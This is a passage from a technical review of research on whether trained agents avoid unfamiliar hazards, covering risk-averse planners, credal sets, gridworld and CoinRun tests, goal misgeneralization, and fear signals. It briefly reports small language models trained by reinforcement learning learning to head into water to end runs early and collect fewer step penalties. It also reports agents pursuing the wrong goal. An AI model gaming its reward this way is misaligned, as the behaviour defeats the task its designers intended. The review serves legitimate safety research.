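The gap between 29% and 89% comes from whether the worst network is chosen separately for each picture or once for all of them. Suppose that for each picture of clothing, 40% of the networks give a reward of 1 to the digit the planner has chosen, and the rest give 0. If the planner considers one picture at a time, the worst of 20 networks almost certainly gives its digit a reward of 0, so asking for help, which earns 0.25, is better. If it plans for 10,000 pictures at once, each network rewards its choices on some pictures but not others, and even the worst network overall may give an average reward close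 to 0.4. For the same reason, planning for the worst case over a whole route in Lavaland was less cautious than planning for the worst case at each step.

On letters, the 1-of-20 planner asked 6% of the time in the all-images version and 68% when it planned for single images. It seldom asked about letters that look like digits, and it labeled almost every O as a 0 and about 80% of the letters S as a 5. (The opposite appears in one passage of the paper's appendix, but the recorded actions match the main text.) This is a serious limitation for unseen hazards, because if all the networks mistake a new kind of hazard for something harmless that it resembles, they do not disagree, and an aversion to disagreement offers no protection.

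Part of the difference between the single network and the 1-of-20 planner comes from using an ensemble, not from risk aversion. If the networks split evenly over the ten digits, each digit has an average reward of 0.1, so a risk-neutral planner that averages the whole ensemble will ask for help, while a planner with one network won't, because its network predicts a high reward for one digit. Comparing planners that share the ensemble and differ only in $k$ and $N$ isolates the effect of risk aversion better. For letters in the all-images version, the single network asked about 1% of the time, the ensemble planner with no aversion 3%, and the most averse planner 6%.

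Caution lowered the share of correct answers only slightly on familiar images. When planning for single digits, the 1-of-20 planner answered 96.9% correctly and asked for help on 2.8%, while the 10-of-10 planner answered 99.4% correctly and almost never asked. On new images, how often the averse planners asked depended heavily on the reward for help. They asked less often when the reward was 0.1 and almost every time when it was 0.5, though the ranking of the planners stayed the same.

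A designer could get the same result in this task by telling the agent to ask for help (action eleven) whenever an image looks unfamiliar. That rule would not work in two variations of the task. The first has no help action, and answering with digit $a$ gives $a+1$ if it is right and $-(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong. A blind guess then averages −0.1 whichever digit the agent picks, but a wrong 0 gives −0.22 and a wrong 9 gives −1.22. On images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 planners chose lower digits than the risk-neutral ones. The second variation has a help action that gives 0.05 when a signal in the input is on and −1.22 when it is off. The risk-averse planners asked for help much more often than the risk-neutral ones when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked for help and shifted to lower digits instead.

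### Caution needs a familiar alternative

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also trained the networks on 1%, 10% or all of the digits, adding random noise to the rewards so that the networks could not learn from a single example that asking for help always gives the same reward. With 1% of the data, or 600 images, making the planner more averse did not make it ask for help more often when shown clothing or letters. With 10%, it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full data.

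With so few examples, the networks had not learned that the help action reliably gives 0.25, so they disagreed about help as well as about the digits. If the lowest of the 20 networks' predictions is −0.1 for help and 0 for some digit, a risk-averse planner will choose the digit. An agent that is uncertain about every action has no safe one to prefer, however averse it is. On familiar digits, where the networks disagreed less about the answer, aversion had an effect even with 1% of the data. The 1-of-20 planner asked for help on 5.8% of single digits, and the 10-of-10 planner on 0.3%.

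More training can therefore make an agent more cautious about things it has never encountered. As a robot learns more about dirt, it becomes more certain that a detour over dirt is acceptable, which makes the detour a better alternative to crossing lava.

### Obstacles that used to be off the road

The last experiment in *Learning to Be Cautious* involves planning over many steps. A car drives along a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. It can see two rows ahead but can move up to three rows per step, so it can move beyond what it sees. It earns 1 for each space forward, loses 2 for each space off the road, and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appear only on the shoulders. In the test, they also appear on the road, so the car faces a known hazard in a new place.

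The training data cannot show whether obstacles on the road are harmful. Some of the 2,000 networks predicted the penalty on the road too, and others did not. A car that hits an obstacle on the road at speed $v$ earns $v$ for that step if obstacles there are harmless, and $v - 2v = -v$ if the penalty applies. If a planner gives the penalty a probability of $q$, its expected reward for the step is $(1-2q)v$. This increases with speed when $q$ is below one half, so the planner gains on average by driving through the obstacle as fast as it can. In the worst case, a collision at full speed gives −3 and one at the lowest speed gives −1, so slowing down helps.

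Each planner drew 20 networks at a time and averaged the worst 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20. The more risk-averse planners drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. The risk-neutral planner, which averaged all 20, drove at full speed almost all the time, as it had in training. Its belief was as uncertain as the others', so this experiment confirms in practice that reward uncertainty does not make a planner cautious if it only averages over that uncertainty.

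The demonstration is small, and the method requires evaluating the policy exactly under every sampled reward function and assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best k-of-N policy as the number of rounds $T$ grows, but the guarantee is far too loose to be informative about their experiment. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and the 100 rounds they ran, it allows a shortfall of about 45 times the largest possible reward, while the values of any two policies differ by at most twice that reward on the paper's scale. Better evidence of convergence is that the policies' values leveled off quickly and varied little between runs.

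### A range of crash probabilities

Löhr and colleagues represent uncertainty with a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with the data. In their driving test, the unknown quantity is the chance of crashing in a hazard cell. The credal set contains every crash probability under which the recorded data are at least 15% as likely as under the best-fitting one. If a cell has $n$ observations and no recorded crash, the best-fitting probability is zero and the set contains every $p$ with

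$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.15, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \le 1 - 0.15^{1/n}$$

The upper limit is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

A car has to reach a target on a small map. The direct route takes eight steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. The detour takes 26 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the target adds 40. The direct route returns 32 if the car doesn't crash, but it crashes 27% of the time, and the route's average return is 20.4. The detour always returns 14.

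Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that plan from a fixed record with between 1 and 50 observations of each hazard cell and 1,000 of every other cell. They drew 150 records for each number of hazard observations and drove each resulting route 1,000 times.

The risk-neutral agent with a point estimate almost always took a route through the hazard and crashed on about 27% of its drives. This behavior is correct for its objective, because the direct route has the higher average return.

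The second agent also uses a point estimate, but maximizes CVaR at 10%. If it knew the true probabilities, it would take the detour, because the direct route has a CVaR of about −12. It accepts the direct route only if it estimates the chance of a crash at less than about 4%. It estimates a zero chance of a crash in any cell with no recorded crash. After one observation of each cell, a direct path through three of them has a 73% chance of having no recorded crashes. After eight observations of each, the chance is 8%. The agent therefore drives into the hazard while the data are sparse and avoids it once they contain crashes.

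The third agent has the same CVaR objective but plans for the worst crash probabilities in the credal set. It took the detour regardless of the number of observations and never crashed, but its average reward was about 6 lower than that of the direct route.

A larger map gave the same pattern, but the CVaR agent with a point estimate needed more observations before it became safe. The direct route on this map crosses twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% crash probability, for a total risk of about 13%. Its average return is 169.4, only slightly better than the detour's 164. The point-estimate agent took the direct route with up to 67 observations per cell. With 90, it still crossed the hazard for 73% of the records, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The agent with a credal set again never crashed.

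The delay is partly due to selection. The hazard belt on the larger map has 329 cells, and after 67 observations about 45% of them have no recorded crash. A planner that trusts its estimates can pick a path through these cells, although they are no safer than the others.

In both maps, the detour was the right choice for the third agent at every stage, so the test cannot show how readily it would take a shortcut that only looks dangerous. For the small map, we can calculate that if the hazard cells were harmless, the agent would need nearly 80 clean observations of each before it took the direct route.

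### What the credal set adds

Löhr and colleagues present the comparison between the second and third agents as isolating the contribution of the credal set. But the third agent chooses actions according to the set's least favorable member, which is itself a form of ambiguity aversion, so the two agents differ in their attitude towards uncertainty as well as in their beliefs.

An ordinary Bayesian belief could have prevented the same failure without this extra attitude. If the CVaR agent starts by treating all crash probabilities from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after eight observations of a cell without a crash, it estimates a 10% chance of crashing there. Over three such cells, the chance of a crash is 27%, so the agent takes the detour. The point estimate fails because it assigns zero probability to a crash.

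In a medical simulation in the same paper, a program has to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis costs 20, far more than any unnecessary treatment. One group of septic patients has unusual symptoms, and Löhr and colleagues varied the number of these patients in the training data from 0 to 120. A method that trains on the worst share of its own errors avoided the costly mistakes as long as the data contained some of these patients. With none, it did as badly as a risk-neutral program. For the program with credal sets, the average cost in the worst 10% of cases stayed between 6.4 and 6.9.

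This program builds its credal set by counting the training examples whose recorded features resemble the new patient's, and the set is wide when there are few. In the main version of the simulation, applying the CVaR rule to a point estimate also reduced the worst costs, but by admitting nearly everyone to intensive care, at about three times the average cost. With the credal set, the program applied most of its caution to patients who resembled few training examples. As with the ensemble and the letter O, this depends on the features placing an unfamiliar case far from the familiar ones.

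### The combination that the driving test leaves out

The table arranges the results of both studies by the agent's belief and by whether its aversion is switched off or on. The aversion is to disagreement between reward functions in *Learning to Be Cautious* and to known risk in the driving test.

| | Aversion off | Aversion on |
|---|---|---|
| **One estimate** | A single network asks for help on under 2% of clothing images. The point-estimate driver crashes on 27% of drives. | A k-of-N planner with one network would act like that network. The CVaR driver enters the hazard until the data contain crashes. |
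| **Many candidates** | The risk-neutral ensemble planner drives at full speed. Löhr and colleagues did not test a driver of this kind. | The 1-of-20 planner asks for help on 29% or 89% of clothing images and slows down on the road. The credal CVaR driver never crashes. |

The missing driver has a credal set but no aversion to known risk. It chooses the route with the highest expected return under the worst crash probabilities in the set. Löhr and colleagues mention this as a special case of their own rule, and their figures are detailed enough to work out when it would accept the direct route.

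If $p$ is the highest crash probability in the set for each hazard cell, the worst-case expected return of the direct route is

$$32(1-p)^3 - 10p - 11p(1-p) - 12p(1-p)^2$$

The last three terms are the returns after a crash in the first, second or third hazard cell. At the true value of 10%, the formula gives 20.4. The ordinary cells also have credal sets, with an upper limit of 0.19% after 1,000 crash-free observations. Over the 25 cells of the detour, this lowers its worst-case value from 14 to 12.4. The direct route crosses only four such cells, so its worst-case value falls much less.

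Suppose the recorded crashes match the true rate of one in ten. The missing driver would then behave as follows:

| Observations per hazard cell | Highest crash probability in the set | Worst-case value of direct route | Worst-case value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | −0.1 | 12.4 | detour |
| 50 | 20% | 10.8 | 12.4 | detour |
| 100 | 17% | 13.6 | 12.4 | direct route |
| 200 | 15% | 15.6 | 12.4 | direct route |

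The driver switches to entering the hazard after about 73 observations, when the upper limit falls to 18%. Ten observations would be enough if, by luck, none of them were crashes. After the switch, the driver crashes on 27% of its drives, as the risk-neutral driver does, and further data only make it more confident in this choice. The CVaR driver with a point estimate instead enters the hazard early and avoids it later.

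Löhr and colleagues tested up to 50 observations on the small map, and in that range the missing driver would usually have looked as safe as their own agent. On the larger map, the direct route's advantage is so slight that the driver would keep to the detour until it had several thousand observations per cell. The experiment shows that CVaR is not enough without a representation of ignorance, but the credal set alone would probably have produced most of the same safe results. CVaR would have made a difference only with much more data.

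The driving test also involves a different unknown from the one in the lava story. The agents know that a crash carries a penalty of 8 and are unsure only how likely it is, because they have too little data. They have at least one observation of every hazard cell, so neither the kind of hazard nor its location is new to them. Of the two studies, only *Learning to Be Cautious* tests uncertainty about rewards. In that study, the agents that faced a wholly new kind of thing were classifying pictures, where the penalty for a wrong answer was small.

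### Earlier attempts

Two methods from around 2020 already combined learned uncertainty with risk aversion, but in ways that answer different questions.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained an ensemble to predict what happens next across a variety of practice environments in which accidents did no harm. They then placed the agent, CARL, in a new environment where accidents ended the run. In one test it had to balance longer poles than it had practiced with, and in another it had to drive a wider car. CARL predicts many possible outcomes for each plan and scores the plan by the worst half of them. As it updates its predictions with experience, the predicted outcomes draw closer together and it becomes less cautious. It earned higher rewards with fewer accidents than the comparison methods.

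CARL's imagined outcomes vary partly because its networks disagree and partly because each network's predictions include chance. Scoring a plan by the worst half of its imagined outcomes makes the agent averse to both sources of variation. A second version instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of an accident, averaged over the networks. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choices if its reward function included a fixed penalty for each accident, so this version isn't risk-averse in the sense used here. In both versions the dynamics are unfamiliar, but the agent has already learned from practice which kinds of state are dangerous.

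The uncertainty-aware deep Q-network treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in opposite ways. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) trained two networks to predict the full distribution of returns for each action. The difference between the networks' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of returns on which they agree measures aleatoric uncertainty. The agent lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. It then draws a random value for each action, with a spread that depends on epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest draw.

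One test of the method used a small grid with a cliff. The path along the ledge returned 4.8 on average, but at each step there the wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. A safe path always returned 4. The risk-neutral version learned to walk along the ledge, and the versions with a penalty learned to take the safe path. A version that measured the spread with only one network did not separate uncertainty due to lack of experience from randomness in the environment. It took longer to find the safe path and fell more often while learning.

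At an unfamiliar tile, this agent would be less careful than a risk-neutral one that compares averages. If the detour is worth 4 for certain and the agent's estimate for the tile has a mean of 2 and an epistemic spread of 4, its random draw for the tile exceeds 4 about 31% of the time. The agent then steps on the tile and finds out what it is worth. This is useful in training, where a fall only leads to a restart, but an agent can be averse to known risks and still be drawn towards hazards it has never encountered.

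## What ordinary trained agents do in environments they have not seen

Most trained agents have a network fitted to the rewards they received in training, and they take whichever action the network scores highest. They have neither a distribution over reward functions nor an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight. If such agents reliably avoided unseen hazards, we would need neither reward uncertainty nor risk aversion to explain it. Researchers have tested them since at least 2017, though mostly with familiar hazards on new maps.

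### A bridge that moves by one square

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of small test environments, one of which has a bridge across a lake of lava. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single map and is then tested with the bridge one square higher or lower.

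Two standard algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, had average returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the test maps, even though Leike and colleagues had discarded the worst quarter of the training runs. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which gives a return of −100.

Training on only one map does little to make the network take account of the lava. The lava squares are the same in every training input, so they add a constant to what the network computes. Training determines the size of that constant, but not how much each square contributes to it. Moving the bridge changes some of the squares, which shifts the total by an arbitrary amount. This may be why the agents behaved erratically instead of walking to where the bridge used to be.

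Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could succeed either by checking where the lava is at each step or by being sensitive to risk. A risk-sensitive agent might learn a route that stays as far as possible from the lava on the training map, so that it would still be safe if the lava shifted by one square. But moves on this map are deterministic, so an agent that maximized CVaR and treated the map as accurate would take the same route as a risk-neutral agent. It would keep its distance only if it assigned some probability to slipping or to the lava's edge being somewhere else.

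Language models have since attempted the same task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models from 2025 the map as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards. The best possible score is about 40. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.5, two GPT models about −35, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct −55. The models correctly identified the letter L as lava. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini moved up into a lava square because it had wrongly concluded that it was below the gap. A different attitude to risk would not have corrected this mistake about position. Smaller models did well after reinforcement learning on the task itself.

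### One lava square on a small map

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied agents trained on more than one map. Each map was a five-by-five grid with walls, one goal and one square of lava. Reaching the goal gave +1 and stepping on the lava gave −1, and either ended the run. Otherwise the run ended after 50 steps with a reward of 0. In one version the agent could see the whole map. In a harder one it saw only the three-by-three block around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

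The agents were *deep Q-networks*. Such a network estimates the return from each possible move, and the agent makes the move with the highest estimate. After training on 1,000 maps, the agents still walked into lava on some new ones. Seeing the whole map helped them reach the goal more often but did not much change how often they stepped on lava.

An agent could have avoided the lava by standing still for 50 steps, and Kenton and colleagues counted running out of time as an acceptable failure. But the agents had no particular reason to learn to wait when in doubt, because reaching the goal always gave more reward than waiting on the training maps.

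Two changes reduced lava deaths significantly, even with few training maps. The first was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates. In one test state, one of the nine would have sent the agent into the lava, but the average did not. Suppose each network rates a safe move above the fatal one by 1 on average, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A single network then rates the fatal move higher 16% of the time, and the average of nine does so about 0.1% of the time. Averaging does not help if all nine networks make the same mistake.

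The second change added a classifier that blocks dangerous moves. Kenton and colleagues trained it on the moves recorded in training, each labeled by whether it had led into lava. If the classifier rates the agent's first choice as too dangerous, the agent tries its next choice, and the run ends if the classifier blocks every move. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier solved fewer new maps than those without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

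Neither change makes the agent averse to risk or to uncertainty about rewards. The ensemble agent acts on the average estimate, so it is still risk-neutral. It does better because its estimates are more accurate. The classifier adds a rule against a danger the agent has already experienced many times. It would have no examples from which to recognize a new kind of hazard.

### Warnings in CoinRun

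CoinRun is a computer-generated platform game in which an agent starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. The agent received a reward of 5 for reaching the coin and −5 for falling into lava or running out of time. They trained five agents separately on each of several sets of levels, ranging from 10 levels to 200. Letting the five agents vote, or averaging their policies, reduced lava deaths on new levels only slightly, and only with the 10-level set.

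They suspect that this is because the fatal decision comes earlier in CoinRun, where the agent jumps and, a few steps later, lands in lava it can no longer avoid. On the grid, the agent dies on the move that takes it into the lava.

The agents' disagreement was more useful as a warning. Each agent had its own estimate of the return to come, and Kenton and colleagues combined the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five estimates into a score,

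$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

They tested whether this score could help decide when to call for human help. For agents trained on 10 levels, using both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ predicted a death on the next step better than using $\mu$ alone. Adding $\sigma$ helped less for predicting deaths up to ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on 25 levels. An agent one step from death is often already in the air, so in this game the most accurate warnings tend to come too late to save it.

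In all these tests, the agents had encountered lava in training, and only the layout was new. Kenton and colleagues explicitly ask whether agents can avoid dangers they have already encountered. The agents' failures suggest we should not expect them to do better with a wholly new kind of hazard.

### What a network computes for an unfamiliar input

Training corrects a network's output only for the inputs it receives. Suppose the first layer of a network computes a weighted sum $h = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and the input $x_k$ is 1 on lava and 0 everywhere else. Training changes the weight $w_k$ in proportion to

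$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\, x_k$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error. If there is no lava in training, $x_k$ is always 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. One network might then rate lava above dirt and another rate it below. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at every step. In that case $w_k$ approaches 0, and the network treats lava like a square with nothing on it. With camera images there is no separate input for lava, so the estimate depends on which familiar things the lava resembles.

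A network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs can still follow a pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight sets of images and texts. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards a constant, close to the best prediction that a network could make without looking at the input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

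Here $y_i$ are the correct outputs in training, and $f^*$ is their average if the error is squared. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants the network adds at each layer, which together come close to $f^*$.

This can make an agent cautious. In one of their tasks, the agent either assigns an image to one of ten classes or abstains. A right answer gives +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. Averaged over the training images, each class has a reward of

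$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

A network whose outputs move towards these averages will rate abstaining highest, and the agent did abstain more often as the researchers added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label during its training.

The agent is risk-neutral, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, although Kang and colleagues call its behavior "risk-sensitive". It is cautious because wrong answers were heavily penalized in training, which lowered the average reward. This average works somewhat like a pessimistic prior.

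The rewards determine how far the prediction must move before the agent becomes cautious. Suppose a network predicts a reward of 1 for some class, and the prediction then moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the average. In this task the prediction becomes $1 - 4.5\lambda$, so the agent abstains once $\lambda$ exceeds 22%. In the digit task from the previous section, a wrong answer gives 0, each digit averages about 0.1 and asking for help gives 0.25. The prediction is then $1 - 0.9\lambda$, and the agent asks for help only when $\lambda$ exceeds 83%. This may partly explain why the single network in that task asked for help on fewer than 2% of clothing images.

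Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered digit images to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages when the images contained a certain kind of noise, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. A new hazard could mislead a network in the same way, as the letter O did in the digit task.

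The study that found this tendency left tasks with many steps, including those for Q-networks, to later work. If it holds there too, an agent facing something unfamiliar would take the action that was best on average in training. In CoinRun, that would probably be moving right. But lava in an otherwise ordinary scene may change too little of the input to make the network fall back on that action at all.

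### Uncertainty that the training maps conceal

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that better networks would not remove the whole problem. Its example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a map of the zoo or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It learns to read every training map perfectly, so training favors the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but nothing in its training rewarded that.

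A new zoo's map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot has not learned enough to read it reliably, so for practical purposes their location is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues express this as a *partially observable* decision problem, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see everything that affects its results. At the start of each run, chance selects one environment $M$ from all those consistent with the training data $D$, and the agent is not told which. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in the test is

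$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

They call this an *epistemic POMDP*. The formula applies even if the agent doesn't represent uncertainty, so an ordinary agent acts as if one of these environments were the only possibility.

Their simplest experiment used pictures of clothing. The agent had to guess what each picture showed, losing 1 point for every wrong guess, until it was right or had guessed 20 times. A deep Q-network learned the correct answers for its training pictures. When it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same guess until it reached the limit.

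Suppose two labels are plausible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. An agent that always guesses the more likely label loses 4 on average, while one that tries the other label after a mistake loses 0.2. If the agent cannot remember its guesses, it should choose labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. In this case the ratio is two to one, and the average loss is about 0.8.

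Under the same framework, a risk-neutral agent can also stay where it is. One proof uses two equally likely environments. In the first, action A always gives +1 and action B gives −2. In the second, these rewards are swapped. Staying put gives 0 in both. A and B each average −0.5, so a policy without memory does best by staying, although staying is not the best action in either environment. A training method that looks for the best action in a single environment will therefore never find this policy.

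The agent stays because the average rewards are negative, so the posterior mean again determines the choice. But an agent that remembers its first reward can try A and switch to B if A gives −2. Over $T$ steps this earns $T - 1.5$ on average. Trying A is therefore worthwhile even if there are only two steps because, as with the unknown tile, the agent can use what it learns.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, with 200 training levels each. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than a standard algorithm in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained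 policy's, while LEEP's did not.

These scores measure reward, so they do not show whether LEEP avoids hazards better. LEEP also isn't pessimistic, because its combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four policies favors, which could include stepping on something the other three avoid.

### The wrong feature

An agent can also remain skillful in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained such an agent on 100,000 levels. It picked up the moved coin in 59% of test levels, barely above the 55.5% baseline, so it seems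 to have collected most of the coins only because they were on its way.

These agents kept avoiding lava, but lava blocks the way to both the coin and the end of the level. An agent needs to jump over it whether it has learned to get the coin or to run right. An agent that has learned to run right would not need to avoid a hazard that damages something the engineer cares about but doesn't stop the agent.

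An agent can learn to avoid the wrong feature in the same way. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. An agent that learned to avoid red lava this way might go around a red carpet and walk into green acid. The agent settles on color or shape and gives no sign that the other fits its training equally well.

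More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which feature to vary, and that is difficult when nobody has thought of the hazard.

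### Hazard tests since 2025

Recent work often calls this kind of test *zero-shot*. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this means the agent has to cope with the changed environment without practicing in it first. Many of these tests put familiar hazards in new places. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses grids derived from the bridge map of Leike and colleagues, with lava placed randomly. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), obstacles block the agent's usual route only in the test. The agents in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) train with obstacles near the center and then face tasks outside that range.

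Obstacles with new shapes seem to cause less trouble. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a navigation policy among densely packed cylinders and cubes instead of the usual furniture. The policy completed 88.1% of 1,010 tasks before reinforcement learning and 90.1% after, so it could avoid most of the unfamiliar shapes even before that training. However, only the obstacles' appearance was new, since the danger was still a collision, as it is with furniture.

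Transfer is less reliable for robot arms. In *SafeLoop* (2026), a safety system trained end to end by reinforcement learning performed well on one set of tasks but worse on tasks the robot's policy had not trained on. The paper's own system reduces each scene to four measures of risk, which a small decision network uses to choose when the robot should go back to an earlier position. In one comparison, it reduced hazards to the robot's body and to objects by about three quarters each, while the robot's success rate stayed just under 60%. The system relies on its first stage to recognize the risk in an unfamiliar scene.

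*EnvTrap* (2026) comes closer to testing unseen hazards. Its robots work with a guard model trained on examples of dangerous arrangements of objects. GPT-5 proposed new spatial hazards without access to the guard's training data, and the researchers screened them against the training scenarios. For example, an object might be in the path of a door, so that opening the door causes harm. The guard avoided hazards in these scenes without further training, but the robots completed fewer tasks in safe scenes. The guard had already learned about spatial dangers, so although the arrangements were new, the hazards were less novel than the engineer's lava.

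According to *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026), avoiding a danger is an open problem when collecting data on it would be unethical or impractical. The paper suggests that robots could learn from computer-generated dangers, and that a robot should stop or hand over to a person when it detects an unfamiliar situation. The mentor-based guarantees described earlier depend on a similar handover.

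### Learned fear

Some researchers add a signal that works like fear or pain. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated sidewalk where stepping into the street ends the run without a penalty. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences that approach the danger and 38 that do not. While the agent trained, it lost reward whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

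Without the fear signal, runs lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. With it, they lasted 129 steps at a fear threshold of 0.25, 135 at 0.60, and 108 at 0.95, where only a very close match triggered the penalty. None of these agents learned to do the task reliably. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that had a good policy to learn from.

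An older version of the signal, which compared single images, shortened the average run to 61 steps. It gave a small penalty almost all the time, so the agent did best by ending the run early. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar failure in a task where the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. Small language models trained on this task learned to head for the water, because a run that ended there collected fewer step penalties than a long one spent wandering. All four larger models had scored close to the maximum on the task without training.

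The agents of Sanchez and colleagues could learn to avoid the street without stepping into it, but the memory network had examples of that danger. The network would produce a fear penalty for a new kind of hazard only if the hazard looked similar to those examples. Because the penalty is added to the reward, an agent that maximizes the total is still risk-neutral.

A pain signal that an agent must experience for itself can even push it towards unfamiliar hazards. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies agents that choose among jobs while their bodies wear out. Such an agent picks the job with the highest reward whose expected pain stays below a limit, and it initially assumes that untried jobs are painless. The paper proves that pain sends this agent to the untried job with the highest reward, rather than to the gentlest one. For example, suppose three jobs give rewards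 of 10, 8 and 5, and the first turns out to hurt too much. The agent moves to the job with a reward of 8, even if that job is just as harmful and the job with a reward of 5 is gentle.

Remembering pain helps an agent limit the damage. In a simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, an agent without the pain signal could work until the age of 55.2 on average. An agent that felt pain but forgot it after each day could work about one year longer, and one that remembered it could work 4.4 years longer. An agent that spared its knees from the first day worked longest, until 61.5, but it produced less over its career than the one that remembered pain, and it had to know in advance which work was gentle.

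## Inferring the cause from the behaviour of mice and people

Researchers can read an artificial agent's objective in its code, but they have to infer from an animal's behaviour why it avoids something unfamiliar. Shen and Dayan (2025) did this for mice in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, with a model that allows two causes of caution: a prior belief that hazards are likely and a CVaR-style aversion to risk.

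### Mice and an unfamiliar object

The data came from an experiment that Akiti and colleagues published in 2022. Mice spent two days getting used to an open arena, and the experimenters then placed an unfamiliar kind of object near one corner. The object did the mice no harm and gave them no reward.

The mice visited the object briefly, retreated and came back. On a cautious visit, a mouse kept its tail behind its nose the whole time, while on a confident visit it exposed its tail to the object. All 26 mice began with cautious visits. Twelve "brave" mice switched to confident visits and later spent less time at the object. Five "intermediate" mice switched but did not later spend less time there, and nine "timid" mice never switched.

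A mouse in the model leaves a safe nest to spend two, three or four turns at the object. It believes that a predator might detect it there and that the danger grows the longer it stays:

$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{j=2}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j)$$

Here $h_\tau$ is the chance of detection at turn $\tau$, and $\theta_j$ is the danger that turn $j$ adds. The mouse's belief about each $\theta_j$ is a distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation determines how quickly the mouse learns. Suppose a mouse expects $\theta_2$ to be 25%. Ten safe visits lower this expectation to 7% if the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, but only to 22% if it is 5 points. Safe short visits also make longer ones look safer, because $h_3$ and $h_4$ both include $\theta_2$.

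A detected mouse is less likely to escape on a confident visit, but confident visits satisfy more of its curiosity, which the model represents as a pool that drains at the object and slowly refills. The mouse weighs the danger against its curiosity using CVaR at level $\alpha$, applied again at each step. As in the driving test of Löhr and colleagues, the mouse is unsure how likely harm is, not how bad it would be.

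Shen and Dayan fitted nine numbers to each mouse: six for the hazard prior, one for $\alpha$, and two for the size of the curiosity pool and how fast it refills. They simulated the model with many settings and kept those that most closely reproduced the mouse's behaviour. They then varied these settings and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

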